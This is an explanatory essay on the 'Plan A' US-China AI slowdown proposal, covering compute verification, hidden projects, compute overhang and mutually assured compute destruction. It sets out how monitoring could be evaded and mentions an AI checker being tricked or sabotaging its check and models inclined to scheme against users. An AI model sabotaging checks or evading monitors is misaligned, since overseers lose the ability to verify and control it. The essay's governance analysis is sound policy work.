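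Random checks can catch systematic cheating even when they cover very little of the work. If the separate computer repeats one computation in a thousand, an operator has a 99.9% chance of getting away with one forbidden computation, a 37% chance of getting away with a thousand, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting away with ten thousand. The rules must also limit the size of each computation, or an operator could do a lot of forbidden training in a few large computations. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed, simulates a device that slips a training step into otherwise honest work. The chance of detection is about 46% in each monitoring period and exceeds 99.7% after ten periods. These figures come from artificial traffic, not measurements of real chips.

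With enough taps, inspectors could learn more than whether training was under way. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* suggests that traffic records could show that a data centre runs only approved models and doesn't use them for forbidden purposes. They could also show that a safety test was run on the model the company named, not a decoy.

Each government would worry that the other might use the equipment to spy. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes taps on every wire into and out of a data centre, designed so that neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya proposes keeping the taps simple enough for people to inspect physically. The operator could also put its own splitters on the taps' outputs to see everything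 the taps send out.

The computer that repeats the work poses a more serious risk of leaks, because it handles the model and users' messages. Physical isolation might limit any secret transmission from it to about a thousand bits a second. At that rate, leaking a trillion-weight model would take about 250 years. A description of a clever training method or a private conversation is much shorter and could leak in minutes. Plan A would publish the training methods anyway, but it includes a promise to protect customers' data.

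Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs, might solve the privacy problem. In one small experiment, producing a proof took over a million times as long as the original computation. Proving only a random sample of computations would reduce the total work, but MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats these proofs as a tentative second choice until the technology matures.

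### What engineers have built so far

Before inspectors could fit the taps, some data centres would need new transceivers, the parts that turn electrical signals into light. These would work with a type of cable called single-mode fibre. Cankaya points out that not every site needs the change, and the industry is already moving towards this fibre as the default for its optical links. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of the more secure tap in a few months.

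Work on the complete system is at an early stage. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines taps and recomputation on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The engineering firm's *Network Traffic Hashing* measures how fast different equipment can fingerprint traffic. Lucid Computing is fitting monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers so that a government-funded team can attack it. That team controls the test plan and will publish both failures and successes. The aim, according to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, is to learn which combinations of tools survive an attack and what they cost.

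No one is working adequately on much of what remains to be done. *Fides* reports the grades from an Amodo status report on 17 pieces of engineering that the tap-and-recompute method needs. Four are active, six have not started, seven are not on track and one is uncertain. (These add up to 18, so one piece may appear twice.) Work has not started on the software that would make repeated computations match exactly. Security for the recomputing computer and detection of hidden signals leaving a data centre are not on track.

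Memory wiping is the uncertain item. It would stop a rack from gradually building up the results of forbidden training, but in an early test, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Plan A's verification proposal suggests that moving long-term storage out of the racks could cut the time to under an hour.

Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology would be ready in one to two years. That may be realistic if the programme is well funded and the companies cooperate. But by Amodo's grades, most of the pieces were not on track in 2026, so an agreement signed now would have to start with cruder methods, such as human inspectors and switching off chips.

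### What the percentages refer to

Supporters of Plan A quote several reassuring percentages, which are easy to confuse because they have different denominators.

| Figure | Share of what | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | Existing AI chips | Chips that investigators could trace |
| About 99% | AI-relevant compute | Compute in large data centres that owners could declare |
| 0.5% (median) | The world's AI-relevant compute when the agreement starts | Compute that a competent Chinese effort could divert |
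| 0.1% to 1% | The cost of a new data centre | The added cost of verification hardware |

The 99% figure comes from 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the page for Kokotajlo's interview. The figure describes where compute is and doesn't guarantee that owners will be honest. A dishonest owner could remove chips from a large site before declaring it. The other 1% includes chips in small university clusters, even those everyone knows about.

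The AI Futures Project gives an 80% chance that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's compute without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. This estimate assumes that the diversion effort begins a year before the agreement and that the United States carries out its side competently. The 1.5% of chips that investigators would fail to trace is just above this range, so it looks more like a cautious upper figure than a central estimate.

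Astral Codex Ten also applies the 98.5% figure to China alone, saying the United States could be confident of seeing at least that share of China's chips. This doesn't follow from the diversion estimate. If China owned a tenth of the world's compute and hid 0.5% of the world total, it would be hiding 5% of its own, and American auditors would see 95%. The two claims agree only if China owns about a third of the world's compute.

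Verification hardware would add an estimated $10 million to $100 million to the cost of a $10 billion data centre. 80,000 Hours estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion in total. These sums are small compared with what companies already spend on data centres, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

### Hidden projects

A covert project would have far less compute than the lawful projects it was trying to overtake. In its branch about such a project, Plan A assumes the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Roughly half of the world's 200 million are doing AI research at that point, so the lawful researchers have 200 times as much compute. Half a million H100s would also draw about 350 megawatts for the chips alone, which may be why Plan A places its hypothetical secret Chinese programme beneath a hydroelectric dam.

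The AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project with 1.5% of China's compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. The result depends on how much the project learns from published or stolen algorithms and on when the agreement begins. One author considers hidden projects much more worrying if the agreement starts after AI can fully automate coding, because they could then begin with a model that does much of their research.

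Inspection becomes harder in absolute terms as lawful compute grows. Suppose inspectors can safely miss one million H100-equivalents, and the world's stock starts at 200 million and doubles each year.

| Years after the agreement | World stock, in H100-equivalents | Largest share inspectors can miss | What a 0.5% gap would hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 million | 0.5% | 1 million |
| 1 | 400 million | 0.25% | 2 million |
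| 2 | 800 million | 0.125% | 4 million |
| 3 | 1.6 billion | 0.06% | 8 million |

An inspection system that keeps missing the same percentage of compute would miss eight times the safe amount after three years. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a dangerous project by two-thirds each year, the safe amount would by then fall to about 37,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.002% of the stock.

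The stock of chips a government hides before the agreement doesn't grow, so the growing gap would have to come from new production. In this example, the factories make 1.4 billion H100-equivalents over three years. If hiding another million would be dangerous, auditors have to account for all but one in 1,400. That seems possible with inspectors inside a few known factories, but much harder if anyone builds a secret one.

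The table also assumes that a fixed amount of compute is dangerous, however much everyone else has. Plan A puts more weight on the ratio of a small project's compute to that of the lawful projects, since the small project should fall further behind as the lawful ones grow. A reader of the plan objected that the absolute amount could be enough to make a project dangerous. A common estimate is that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly what one H100 can do. The reader put the median diversion at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is enough hardware in principle to run more than a million brains at human speed. Nobody yet knows how to write software that uses the hardware so efficiently, but a secret breakthrough could give a project with little compute more capability than the ratio suggests.

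Even a secret project that succeeded might be exposed before it could win a war. If it needed robots, factories and drones, satellites would probably see the construction. But under Plan A, the world would already be full of fast-growing AI industry, so new construction would stand out less than in a world that had dismantled most of its chips.

### Checking people and ideas

Chip inspections can't enforce a ban on research into better algorithms. MIRI's draft agreement would impose such a ban, and Plan A needs a milder form of it because its ceiling works mainly by limiting progress in algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance but doesn't settle which research they should prohibit.

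Small experiments are the hardest to check. About half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, or about 10^21 operations. Eight H100s running at half their nominal speed could perform that many operations in three days. MIRI's draft would let anyone keep up to sixteen H100s outside a monitored facility, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight.

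However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and some of the most important ones show their full benefit only at scale. Researchers who want to improve frontier models therefore eventually need bigger experiments, which are easier to detect. A ban enforced by detecting these experiments would probably catch researchers at the testing stage, after they had the idea.

Scher lists 28 possible measures. Eight are aimed at covert projects, twelve at organisations that have declared themselves, five at the use of declared chips, and three at keeping dangerous models and algorithms from spreading. Many have precedents. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme for AI might also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Since 1978, the US Nuclear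 Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, and auditors could work inside AI companies in the same way. Employees from several divisions could regularly sign statements that no banned research was taking place, so that a cover-up would require several of them to lie.

Other measures are weaker or more intrusive. Governments could search homes and computers, run sting operations against researchers, or use polygraphs, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. An AI system could read a company's code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure that the system saw all the code, that nobody had tricked it, and that it was not sabotaging the check.

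A workforce of automated researchers is harder for inspectors to find than a group of human experts, because people can copy an AI system in moments and run small models on ordinary computers. But close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people.

Scher expects much of a ban's effect to come from criminal penalties, because most people and investors obey the law. He guesses that a ban would cut total frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If tens of thousands of people do this research now, even 1% of their effort equals the full-time work of a few hundred. Restrictions could therefore slow algorithmic progress a great deal without stopping it. A state that protected its own researchers from prosecution would lose much less than 90% of its research effort.

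### Who interprets the evidence

Officials still have to decide what the evidence means. A critic of Plan A argues that this is the plan's weakest part, because someone must judge whether a missing batch of chips is a bookkeeping error or part of a secret project, and whether a safety case is sound. The critic cites the plan's own list of ways it could fail. In those scenarios the monitoring works, but regulators defer too much to companies, or leaders approve risky systems because they want to believe in their own success. In another, a leader decides to race ahead openly and dares the other countries to stop him.

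One reply is that Plan A relies on incentives rather than good character. Even an unscrupulous leader has a reason to comply if the other side would respond to cheating by destroying the cheater's new data centres. The critic agrees that incentives can deter deliberate cheating but says they do little to stop officials from sincerely misreading unclear evidence in their own favour.

The history of the Chemical Weapons Convention is evidence for the critic's view. Members can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but Scher notes that no country has ever used this power. The AI Futures Project's estimate of covert diversion has the same weakness, because it counts what China could divert without leaving *unambiguous* evidence. A cautious American government might act on weaker evidence and stop the project sooner, while one that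 badly wanted to keep the agreement might ignore it.

But the objection applies less to counting chips than to judging safety. American officials would read China's chip records, and they would have little reason to excuse a discrepancy and might even exaggerate one. With a safety case, though, both governments may want a more capable model and be tempted to approve it. A rival's inspectors are then a poor safeguard because they share the bias.

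Instruments are also harder to separate from officials' conduct than the critic suggests, because better engineering would leave officials less to argue about. Identical computations on AI chips can give slightly different results, and Amodo graded the software to prevent this among the pieces not started. Until that software works, an honest data centre will sometimes fail a check, and officials will be able to blame any failure on the chips.

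The critic proposes a code of conduct that would commit leaders and regulators to tell the truth, take responsibility and repair harm. The code would probably do little by itself, because a leader could sign it and still explain away an alarm. The governments could do more by agreeing beforehand how to respond to a given result. For example, if more than a certain number of sampled computations failed to match, an inspection would begin within days, and neither government would have to accuse the other of cheating.

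## Why a slowdown can make a later explosion faster

Even a well-verified agreement may collapse, and the chips that both countries built while it held will still be there. This compute built up during a slowdown, called compute overhang, would make a later intelligence explosion faster. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson of Forethought compares Plan A to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden structures for studying fire.

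Plan A holds back software from about 2030 while companies keep adding chips. If the agreement then fails, AI systems that were already close to automating AI research can run as far more copies, with far more compute for their experiments.

Forbidden algorithms also accumulate under Plan A, because companies publish even the training methods that governments judge too dangerous to use. Anyone who breaks the agreement can start using them almost at once. If those methods make training ten times as efficient, the cheater gains as much as if it had ten times as many chips. Destroying data centres would not undo this gain in efficiency, because everyone would still know the methods.

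During a slowdown, more groups become able to start an explosion as the world's compute grows. Suppose that in 2030 starting one takes a tenth of the world's compute, so at most ten groups could have enough. Once the world has a hundred times as much compute, the same amount is a thousandth of the total, and up to a thousand groups could have it.

Davidson thinks all this would make the pause unstable. If a rival could secretly reach superintelligence within a week, a government that suspected the rival of trying would have a strong reason to go first. If the agreement collapsed, the race that followed would be faster and more dangerous than if nobody had slowed down.

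### From a year to a day

Davidson's calculation starts from the growth rates in Plan A's scenario. The stock of compute grows about fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) from 2030 to 2033, or 126-fold in total. It grows at that rate for one more year and then about 1.6-fold a year for six years, which multiplies it by a further 79. Davidson rounds both factors to 100, so the world has about 10,000 times as much compute in 2040 as in 2030.

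He then uses an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold rise in compute makes an explosion five times faster. Two tenfold rises by 2033 would make it 25 times faster (5 × 5), and four by 2040 would make it 625 times faster. An explosion that would last a year with 2030 chips would last about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

The fivefold figure matters a great deal because the calculation applies it four times over.

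| Speed-up from each tenfold rise in compute | A one-year explosion in 2033 | A one-year explosion in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 23 days |
| 3 times | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 10 times | 4 days | 53 minutes |

Even in the lowest row, governments would have very little time by 2040. But lowering the number from five to two makes the 2040 explosion 39 times longer, and there is little evidence about which number is right. Nobody has fully automated AI research, so nobody has measured how its speed depends on compute.

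The equation that Chan and colleagues use for software progress gives a rough check on the fivefold figure. Ten times as many chips can run ten times as many AI researchers, which speeds up progress by a factor of 10^λ. A fivefold speedup corresponds to a λ of 0.7, meaning that the extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The historical estimates they cite average 1.40, at which ten times as many researchers would speed up progress 25-fold. That is hard to believe for a workforce already in the millions, because each new researcher would have to make the others more productive. But the estimates do suggest that fivefold isn't an extreme assumption.

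The equation leaves out waiting. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps take a fixed time. If a trial needs a week to produce a result, more chips will not shorten it. Suppose waiting takes up 5% of a one-year explosion, or 18 days. The explosion would then last about 32 days in 2033 and 19 days in 2040, and no amount of compute could bring it below 18 days. AI systems might avoid many of these delays, but to fit a year into a day they would have to avoid nearly all of them at the first attempt. The 600-fold figure is therefore much less reliable than the 25-fold one.

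Even without an overhang, an explosion could last less than a year, and some would be dangerously fast. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models an explosion with compute held constant. It gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten would.

The assumed growth in compute is also fast by present standards. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, OpenAI's stock of compute has been growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold rise would take almost six years. Epoch AI expects growth to slow further, because each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time needed to build. If the world's compute grew 2.2-fold a year from 2030, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would still take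 about ten weeks in 2033. Plan A's faster growth presumably depends on AI systems and robots doing much of the building.

### Why Plan A still lets compute grow

Davidson raised this problem with the AI Futures Project in his comments on a draft. The group accepts some overhang because it wants AI capable enough to help with safety research, and it would rather get that capability from compute than from algorithms, which leak more easily.

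One of the plan's authors estimates that when developers publish their research, a hidden project could use about 67% of the progress that comes from algorithms and data. It could use only about 10% of the progress that comes from training compute, because it would have to steal the model weights. If each source accounts for half of all progress, the hidden project could use about 38% of the total. That share would fall to 21% if compute accounted for four-fifths of progress, and rise to 56% if algorithms and data did.

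Extra compute also pays the safety tax, such as the cost of doing without neuralese.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed a drawback to holding back algorithms while chips accumulate. If regulators suppress easy improvements for years, whoever then makes a breakthrough will have much more compute to work with. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* offers some reassurance about hidden projects, noting that sudden leaps that work with far less compute than frontier models use have been rare. But that doesn't help against a cheater who already has a large share of the world's chips.

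### Caps and permits for chips and robots

In Plan A's scenario, the countries in the agreement let their production of compute and robots grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. The cap covers robots because they can build chip factories, so a country with enough of them could quickly replace any compute it lost.

Shared limits are also meant to keep the American and Chinese economies growing at similar rates. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy growing 150% a year and a Chinese one growing 100%. After ten years, the American economy would have grown ninefold relative to China's. The United States could then crush China, and fear of that could start another arms race.

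Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes a scenario in which companies need a permit to acquire a robot or more compute. Governments auction the permits and use the proceeds to pay a citizens' dividend. A robot permit costs about $200,000, so firms will buy one if they expect the robot to earn more than that, and otherwise go without or sell any permit they hold. If the United States sold all 80 million robot permits at that price, it would raise $16 trillion. The limit on growth later tightens to one doubling a year.

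Capping compute growth at fourfold a year would do little to reduce the overhang. Compute would still grow 64-fold in three years, which on the fivefold assumption would make an explosion 18 times faster instead of 25. If countries allowed only one doubling a year from the start, compute would grow eightfold over the same period, and an explosion that would have taken a year with the original compute would take about 12 weeks.

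Voters might resist a cap that tight, because slower growth in compute would cut everybody's income. Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A pegs the dividend to compute, and that the dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

One critic of the plan expects the robot cap to be the hardest part to negotiate, because no formula looks fair to both China and the United States. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already has. Negotiators would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. Within the United States, Democrats might demand a low cap to protect jobs and Republicans a high one to create wealth. The critic would leave robots out of the first agreement, since there is little danger of rapid rebuilding until there are many more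 of them. But a cap in 2032 may come too late to protect workers, because his median forecast for a large shock to employment is 2031.

Permits for chips would also restrict ordinary users. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a separate proposal, aims for lower costs and sustainability rather than a slowdown. It reports that OpenAI handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day and that an average prompt and its answer take about 8 × 10^14 operations. That comes to roughly 7 × 10^26 operations a year, not far below the amount needed to train the largest models. If a government capped chips regardless of their use, both answering prompts and training models would become more expensive.

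Consumer chips are another possible gap. If their production looked likely to roughly double, someone might be able to gather a dangerous number without being noticed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A would then have governments issue permits for consumer chips, manufacturers redesign them so they can't train AI, or both.

### Freezing hardware and letting software advance

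Davidson proposes the reverse of Plan A. Governments would ban new compute and new chip factories, and let capability rise slowly through better algorithms. This would keep the speed of a possible explosion only roughly constant, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. But these extra researchers would face harder problems, because improving the software uses up the easier ideas, whereas adding chips provides more researchers without using up any.

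Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but he would start with software because a mistake there would be easier to correct. Over the next several years governments will learn whether they can find every hidden project, whether they can reliably destroy each other's data centres, and whether developers can write algorithms that are useless to a thief. If a government began with software and then found that it couldn't trust neuralese models, it could build more data centres, though that would take time. One that began with hardware and then found it couldn't rely on destroying data centres would have to demolish the ones it had, along with the chip factories, while much of its economy depended on them.

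The argument is good, but it understates the permanent effects of software scaling. Nobody can recall an algorithm once it has leaked. Every year of software progress would also help hidden projects, which would keep the gains even if governments later changed course.

To limit the leaks, Davidson suggests that companies could improve their security and favour algorithms that work only with very large amounts of compute. They could also design their chips and software together, so that the software runs badly on other hardware. One reader of Plan A estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress already depends on scale, which would make stolen ideas much less useful to a small project. But better security would be hard to combine with total research transparency, so a government that chose software scaling might have to give up much of the openness that Plan A relies on.

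The other main drawback is less readable systems. Without extra compute, developers can either keep their models' reasoning readable and accept less capable models, or turn to neuralese sooner. Davidson points out that somebody will have to learn to align neuralese systems eventually. Under Plan A, highly capable AI with readable reasoning would help with that work, while his alternative would have to rely on weaker AI.

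Both approaches also depend on regulators being able to hold back software, and one reader doubts that this kind of regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two. In his imagined example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, and its regulator approves the method. Academics abroad notice that the model seems cleverer than its test scores suggest. The American agency has 200 staff and is handling many other complaints, and by the time it contacts India, European and American companies have probably copied the method. A month later there are signs that models trained this way may be more inclined to scheme against their users. The president then has to persuade other leaders to give up something that everyone already uses.

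He would rather control physical things, such as chips, factories and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. His doubts apply most strongly to Plan A's ceiling, which relies on regulators to judge each new training method. A freeze on hardware would slow software progress even if regulators judged badly, because researchers would run short of compute for experiments.

The same reader would go further and destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines inside. Rebuilding them might take 10 to 20 years, and governments could use that time to revive a failed agreement. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute* argues that this would require nothing close to mass surveillance. If governments wait until dangerous AI is cheap to build, they may gradually adopt such surveillance, or bomb data centres in a panic after a disaster.

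One of Plan A's authors replied that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried about hidden projects. A hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage in a world full of data centres, he said, but could gain a great deal in a world without them. The reader answered that most of those chips would probably fail within about five years and that the project would have nowhere to buy more.

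### How much the overhang matters depends on the default risk

The overhang matters little to someone who already expects disaster. Davidson writes that if an explosion is 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it a hundred times faster can't make matters much worse. The overhang matters far more to someone who thinks AI research needs too much compute for a software explosion to happen, and who puts the risk of extinction at 10%. In that case, Plan A would supply the missing compute, and a breakdown could set off an explosion that would otherwise not have happened.

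A simple calculation shows how much these views differ. Suppose a slowdown has a 50% chance of breaking down and carries a 5% risk of disaster if it holds. The total risk of disaster is then 2.5% plus half the risk that follows a breakdown.

| Risk of disaster with no slowdown | The slowdown makes things worse if the risk after a breakdown is above |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15% |
| 25% | 45% |
| 40% | 75% |
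| 52.5% or more | No level: the slowdown never adds to the risk |

One of Plan A's authors gives a world without a slowdown only a 20% chance of a great future. If most of the other 80% is disaster, he can favour the plan even if a breakdown would be fatal. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster without a slowdown is only 10% should reject the plan unless a breakdown would add very little danger, or unless the two sides could get rid of the extra chips before anyone used them. Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction to make that possible.

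The critic of the robot cap doubts that speed is the main source of risk. Knowledge of alignment when the explosion starts may matter more, and each year of slowdown adds to it. He also points out that people and AI systems would have some control over an explosion, so it need not run at the highest possible speed. His argument is strongest if the agreement fails late, after years of useful research. If it failed in 2033, the world would have had three more years of research but, on Davidson's figures, would face an explosion 25 times faster. In the race that followed, each side would be afraid to hold back in case the other did not.

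Another reader doubts that today's language models could set off an explosion soon, because they need slow retraining to learn any deep new skill. But revenue from these models pays for a huge stock of chips, which could run a better kind of AI whenever one is invented. Someone else replied that the models may already have enough technical ability to design a successor that doesn't need such retraining. If the first reader is right, this overhang of chips is already growing with no agreement in force, and part of what Davidson counts as a drawback of Plan A would arise even without the plan.

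## Making compute reversible

Compute reversibility is an arrangement that lets the parties to an agreement destroy or disable the compute they built under it if the agreement fails. Destroying the new chips would remove the compute overhang but would not undo everything else that had changed in the meantime.

People would still know what they had learned, including the forbidden training methods that companies had published. Davidson also thinks Chinese firms would most likely catch up in chip technology. If the forbidden methods made training ten times as efficient, Davidson's fivefold speed-up would apply even without extra chips, and an explosion that would have taken a year before the agreement would take about ten weeks.

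Copies of model weights could also survive. A trillion-weight model fits on a pocket-sized drive, and any suitable chips that remained could run it.

An economy that depended on AI also could not go straight back to its old form. In Plan A's scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and a dividend pegged to compute supports the rest. Destroying the compute would cut off that income at once, while the old jobs would take much longer to return.

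### How mutually assured compute destruction works

Plan A makes compute reversible through mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), in which the United States and China can each destroy or switch off the other's new data centres. Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours several ways the agreement might fail. A country might start an intelligence explosion openly and ignore every threat, or it might stop letting others see what its data centres were doing. The two countries might clash over something unrelated, such as Taiwan.

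Manufacturers would build a switch into every new chip. American chips would work only while they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. Either government could shut down the other country's data centres by no longer sending the messages. The chips would stop when their last message expired. If each message were valid for a week, a cheater might have almost a week of computing left, but if it were valid for only an hour, a broken cable could shut down an honest data centre.

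Someone might find a way around the switches, so Plan A adds a cruder safeguard. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, which borders China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the agreement broke down, each country could send troops into the other's data centres. Kokotajlo recommends using both safeguards. Some people he spoke to thought politicians would never trust a technical device, while others thought politicians would never put their data centres abroad.

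As the troops approached, the people running each data centre would destroy their own chips so that the troops captured nothing useful. The plan relies heavily on this step, because the switches alone would not prevent a seizure. China would be sending the messages that kept the American chips running, so it could capture the chips and keep using them. In 2040 that would raise its share of the world's compute from 20% to 55%. Chips that needed messages from both governments would be safer, since the United States could turn off any that China captured.

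Some compute would survive the breakdown, because each country would keep an agreed reserve, called cold storage, that MACD does not threaten. Davidson describes each reserve as equal to the compute that country had before the agreement. One of Plan A's authors describes it more loosely, as a lower and less frightening amount of compute, split between countries in roughly the old proportions.

The same author suggests that governments could later add things to the reserve that both sides would be happy to see survive. These might include the weights of models built with a large safety tax, or huge numbers of chips with a safe model built permanently into their circuits, so that they could run nothing else. People could then keep some useful AI after a breakdown without having the means to train a more dangerous one.

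### Why the data centres would be near the rival

Many American data centres are in Northern Virginia, close to Washington. China could destroy them only by attacking the American mainland, which Kokotajlo thinks could easily start a world war. American forces would have little chance of holding a site in Mongolia against China, so the United States would have more reason to wreck its chips there and leave. Kokotajlo hopes this would make the destruction "an off-ramp from World War III", though he accepts that it could still lead to a world war.

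One of the plan's authors gives three reasons against putting the data centres farther from the rival. The two armies might fight over them, or the owner might seize and defend its own. Both governments might also decide that destroying distant sites was not worth it, and then race with all the compute they had built.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that making data centres vulnerable would necessarily stabilise the agreement. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations when they are sovereign states. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* quotes Kyle Corbitt, who can't see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in 2030, especially if they learned that China chose Canada as a soft target for the United States. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* does not consider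 this an especially hard problem if the economics work out.

Kokotajlo answers that if Canada refused, China could build somewhere else. A host could ask for money, part ownership, or the right to see what went on inside the data centres. A country with no AI industry of its own, such as Mongolia, might find such a deal attractive.

But a host would also gain the physical power to destroy the data centres on its territory, which Kokotajlo calls a huge concession. In 2040 Mongolia would host about 35% of the world's compute. The United States would then have to worry about Mongolian elections and coups as well as China. Kokotajlo expects complicated negotiations over who should have the power to destroy what, and thinks they could plausibly fail.

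### What each country would have left

According to Davidson, Plan A's scenario for 2040 gives the United States 35% of the world's compute, China 20% and other countries 45%. Cold storage would preserve the earlier split of 80%, 8% and 12%. The table below sets the whole reserve at 100 units and uses Davidson's rounded figure of 10,000-fold growth in compute between 2030 and 2040.

| Owner | Compute in 2040 | Compute after destruction | Share before and after | Size of the fall |
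|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 350,000 | 80 | 35% → 80% | 4,375-fold |
| China | 200,000 | 8 | 20% → 8% | 25,000-fold |
| Other countries | 450,000 | 12 | 45% → 12% | 37,500-fold |

Everyone would lose more than 99.9% of their compute, but the United States would gain relative to the others, going from 1.75 times as much compute as China to ten times as much. An American government that cared mainly about its lead over China might therefore find a breakdown easier to accept than a Chinese government would.

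Negotiators could give China a larger part of the reserve to make its threat more credible. But if the agreement then failed, the United States would have a smaller lead than when it signed, so it would have less reason to sign. Even the 80/8/12 split would not fully restore that lead, because China would keep whatever it had learned about algorithms and chips.

### Detecting and destroying in time

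A threat to destroy a cheater's data centres works only if the rival can act before the explosion ends. Davidson imagines a cheater who first compromises the monitoring equipment and then starts an explosion in secret. Meanwhile, the cheater keeps copying the new weights and research results out of its data centres, and prepares to defend those data centres and to destroy its rival's as soon as the rival notices. Even if the rival destroyed the cheater's data centres halfway through the explosion, the copies could give the cheater a decisive lead in the race to rebuild.

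The next table shows how much of an intelligence explosion would have passed before the chips stopped. The first two explosion lengths follow from Davidson's growth figures. The third assumes 18 days of unavoidable waiting, because a reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that more compute can't shorten every delay.

| Length of the explosion | Chips stop after 6 hours | After 2 days | After 1 week |
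|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hours (2040) | 43% | Already over | Already over |
| 15 days (2033) | 2% | 13% | 47% |
| 19 days (2040, with waiting) | 1% | 11% | 37% |

These percentages measure time, and progress speeds up during an explosion, so less than half of the capability gains would have happened by the halfway point. If fixed delays are common, a rival that noticed within two days could still prevent most of the gains. If they are rare, taking even a few hours to notice could be too long in 2040.

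Kokotajlo thinks research transparency would make it much faster to detect forbidden work. If auditors visited once a month, a company could start such work as soon as they left. Under Plan A, data centres would publish logs of their research in real time, and rival companies, foreign governments and outside scientists could all raise the alarm. That should work well against a company that cheats openly or disguises a forbidden experiment badly. It would work less well against a government that had learned to falsify the logs, and such a government could use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses.

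Davidson proposes that AI developers everywhere build in safeguards that stop their systems from looking for such weaknesses. He admits this is tricky, because engineers need to study the same weaknesses to fix them. A government that decided to break the agreement might also remove the safeguards from its own systems.

Slow connections would make it harder to get the weights out, and Astral Codex Ten also suggests having guards search people for storage drives. Neither precaution would reliably stop a short description of a better training method from getting out.

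A country that detects cheating also has to act quickly. The cheater might have secretly disabled the switches in its chips, and it could use its new AI to disrupt its rival's forces while its own troops landed at the data centres to defend them. Davidson suggests barring each country from keeping a military presence near its own data centres or near the country that hosts them. China could accept that more easily than the United States, because the United States has troops in Japan and South Korea and China has no comparable bases in North America.

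### Whether a government would give the order

Davidson's biggest worry is that a government might decide not to destroy its rival's compute even if it could do so in time. If the United States broke the agreement and China found out, for example, the outcome would depend on what each country did next.

| | The United States destroys Chinese data centres | The United States leaves them alone |
|---|---|---|
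| China destroys American data centres | Both countries fall back on cold storage, and both economies lose most of their AI | China keeps its data centres, and the United States has only cold storage |
| China leaves them alone | The United States keeps its data centres, and China has only cold storage | Both keep their data centres and race, with the United States ahead |

China would have to expect retaliation if it attacked, so it would be choosing between both countries losing almost all their compute and entering a race from behind. An attack would cause certain and immediate economic damage. It would also leave the two countries unequal, because the United States might have saved its new research, and China would fall back to a tenth of America's compute.

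In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps a country from launching a nuclear attack, which is what deterrence is meant to prevent. MACD is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, and an attack on data centres is the punishment for starting one, so fear of retaliation makes the injured country less willing to punish the cheater. Rodriguez adds that leaving a violation unpunished would not directly kill a country's citizens, as a nuclear attack would, while punishing it could impoverish them.

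Waiting is also dangerous, because a cheater who has been discovered might attack first and leave its rival with only cold storage. Fear of this could push the rival to act quickly, which would make the threat more credible, but it could also push a government to destroy data centres over a false alarm.

Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge and says this is deliberate. If destroying compute were cheap, a government might threaten to do it over a tariff dispute. He wants governments to use it only against something they fear more than that cost, and to settle lesser disputes by ordinary diplomacy.

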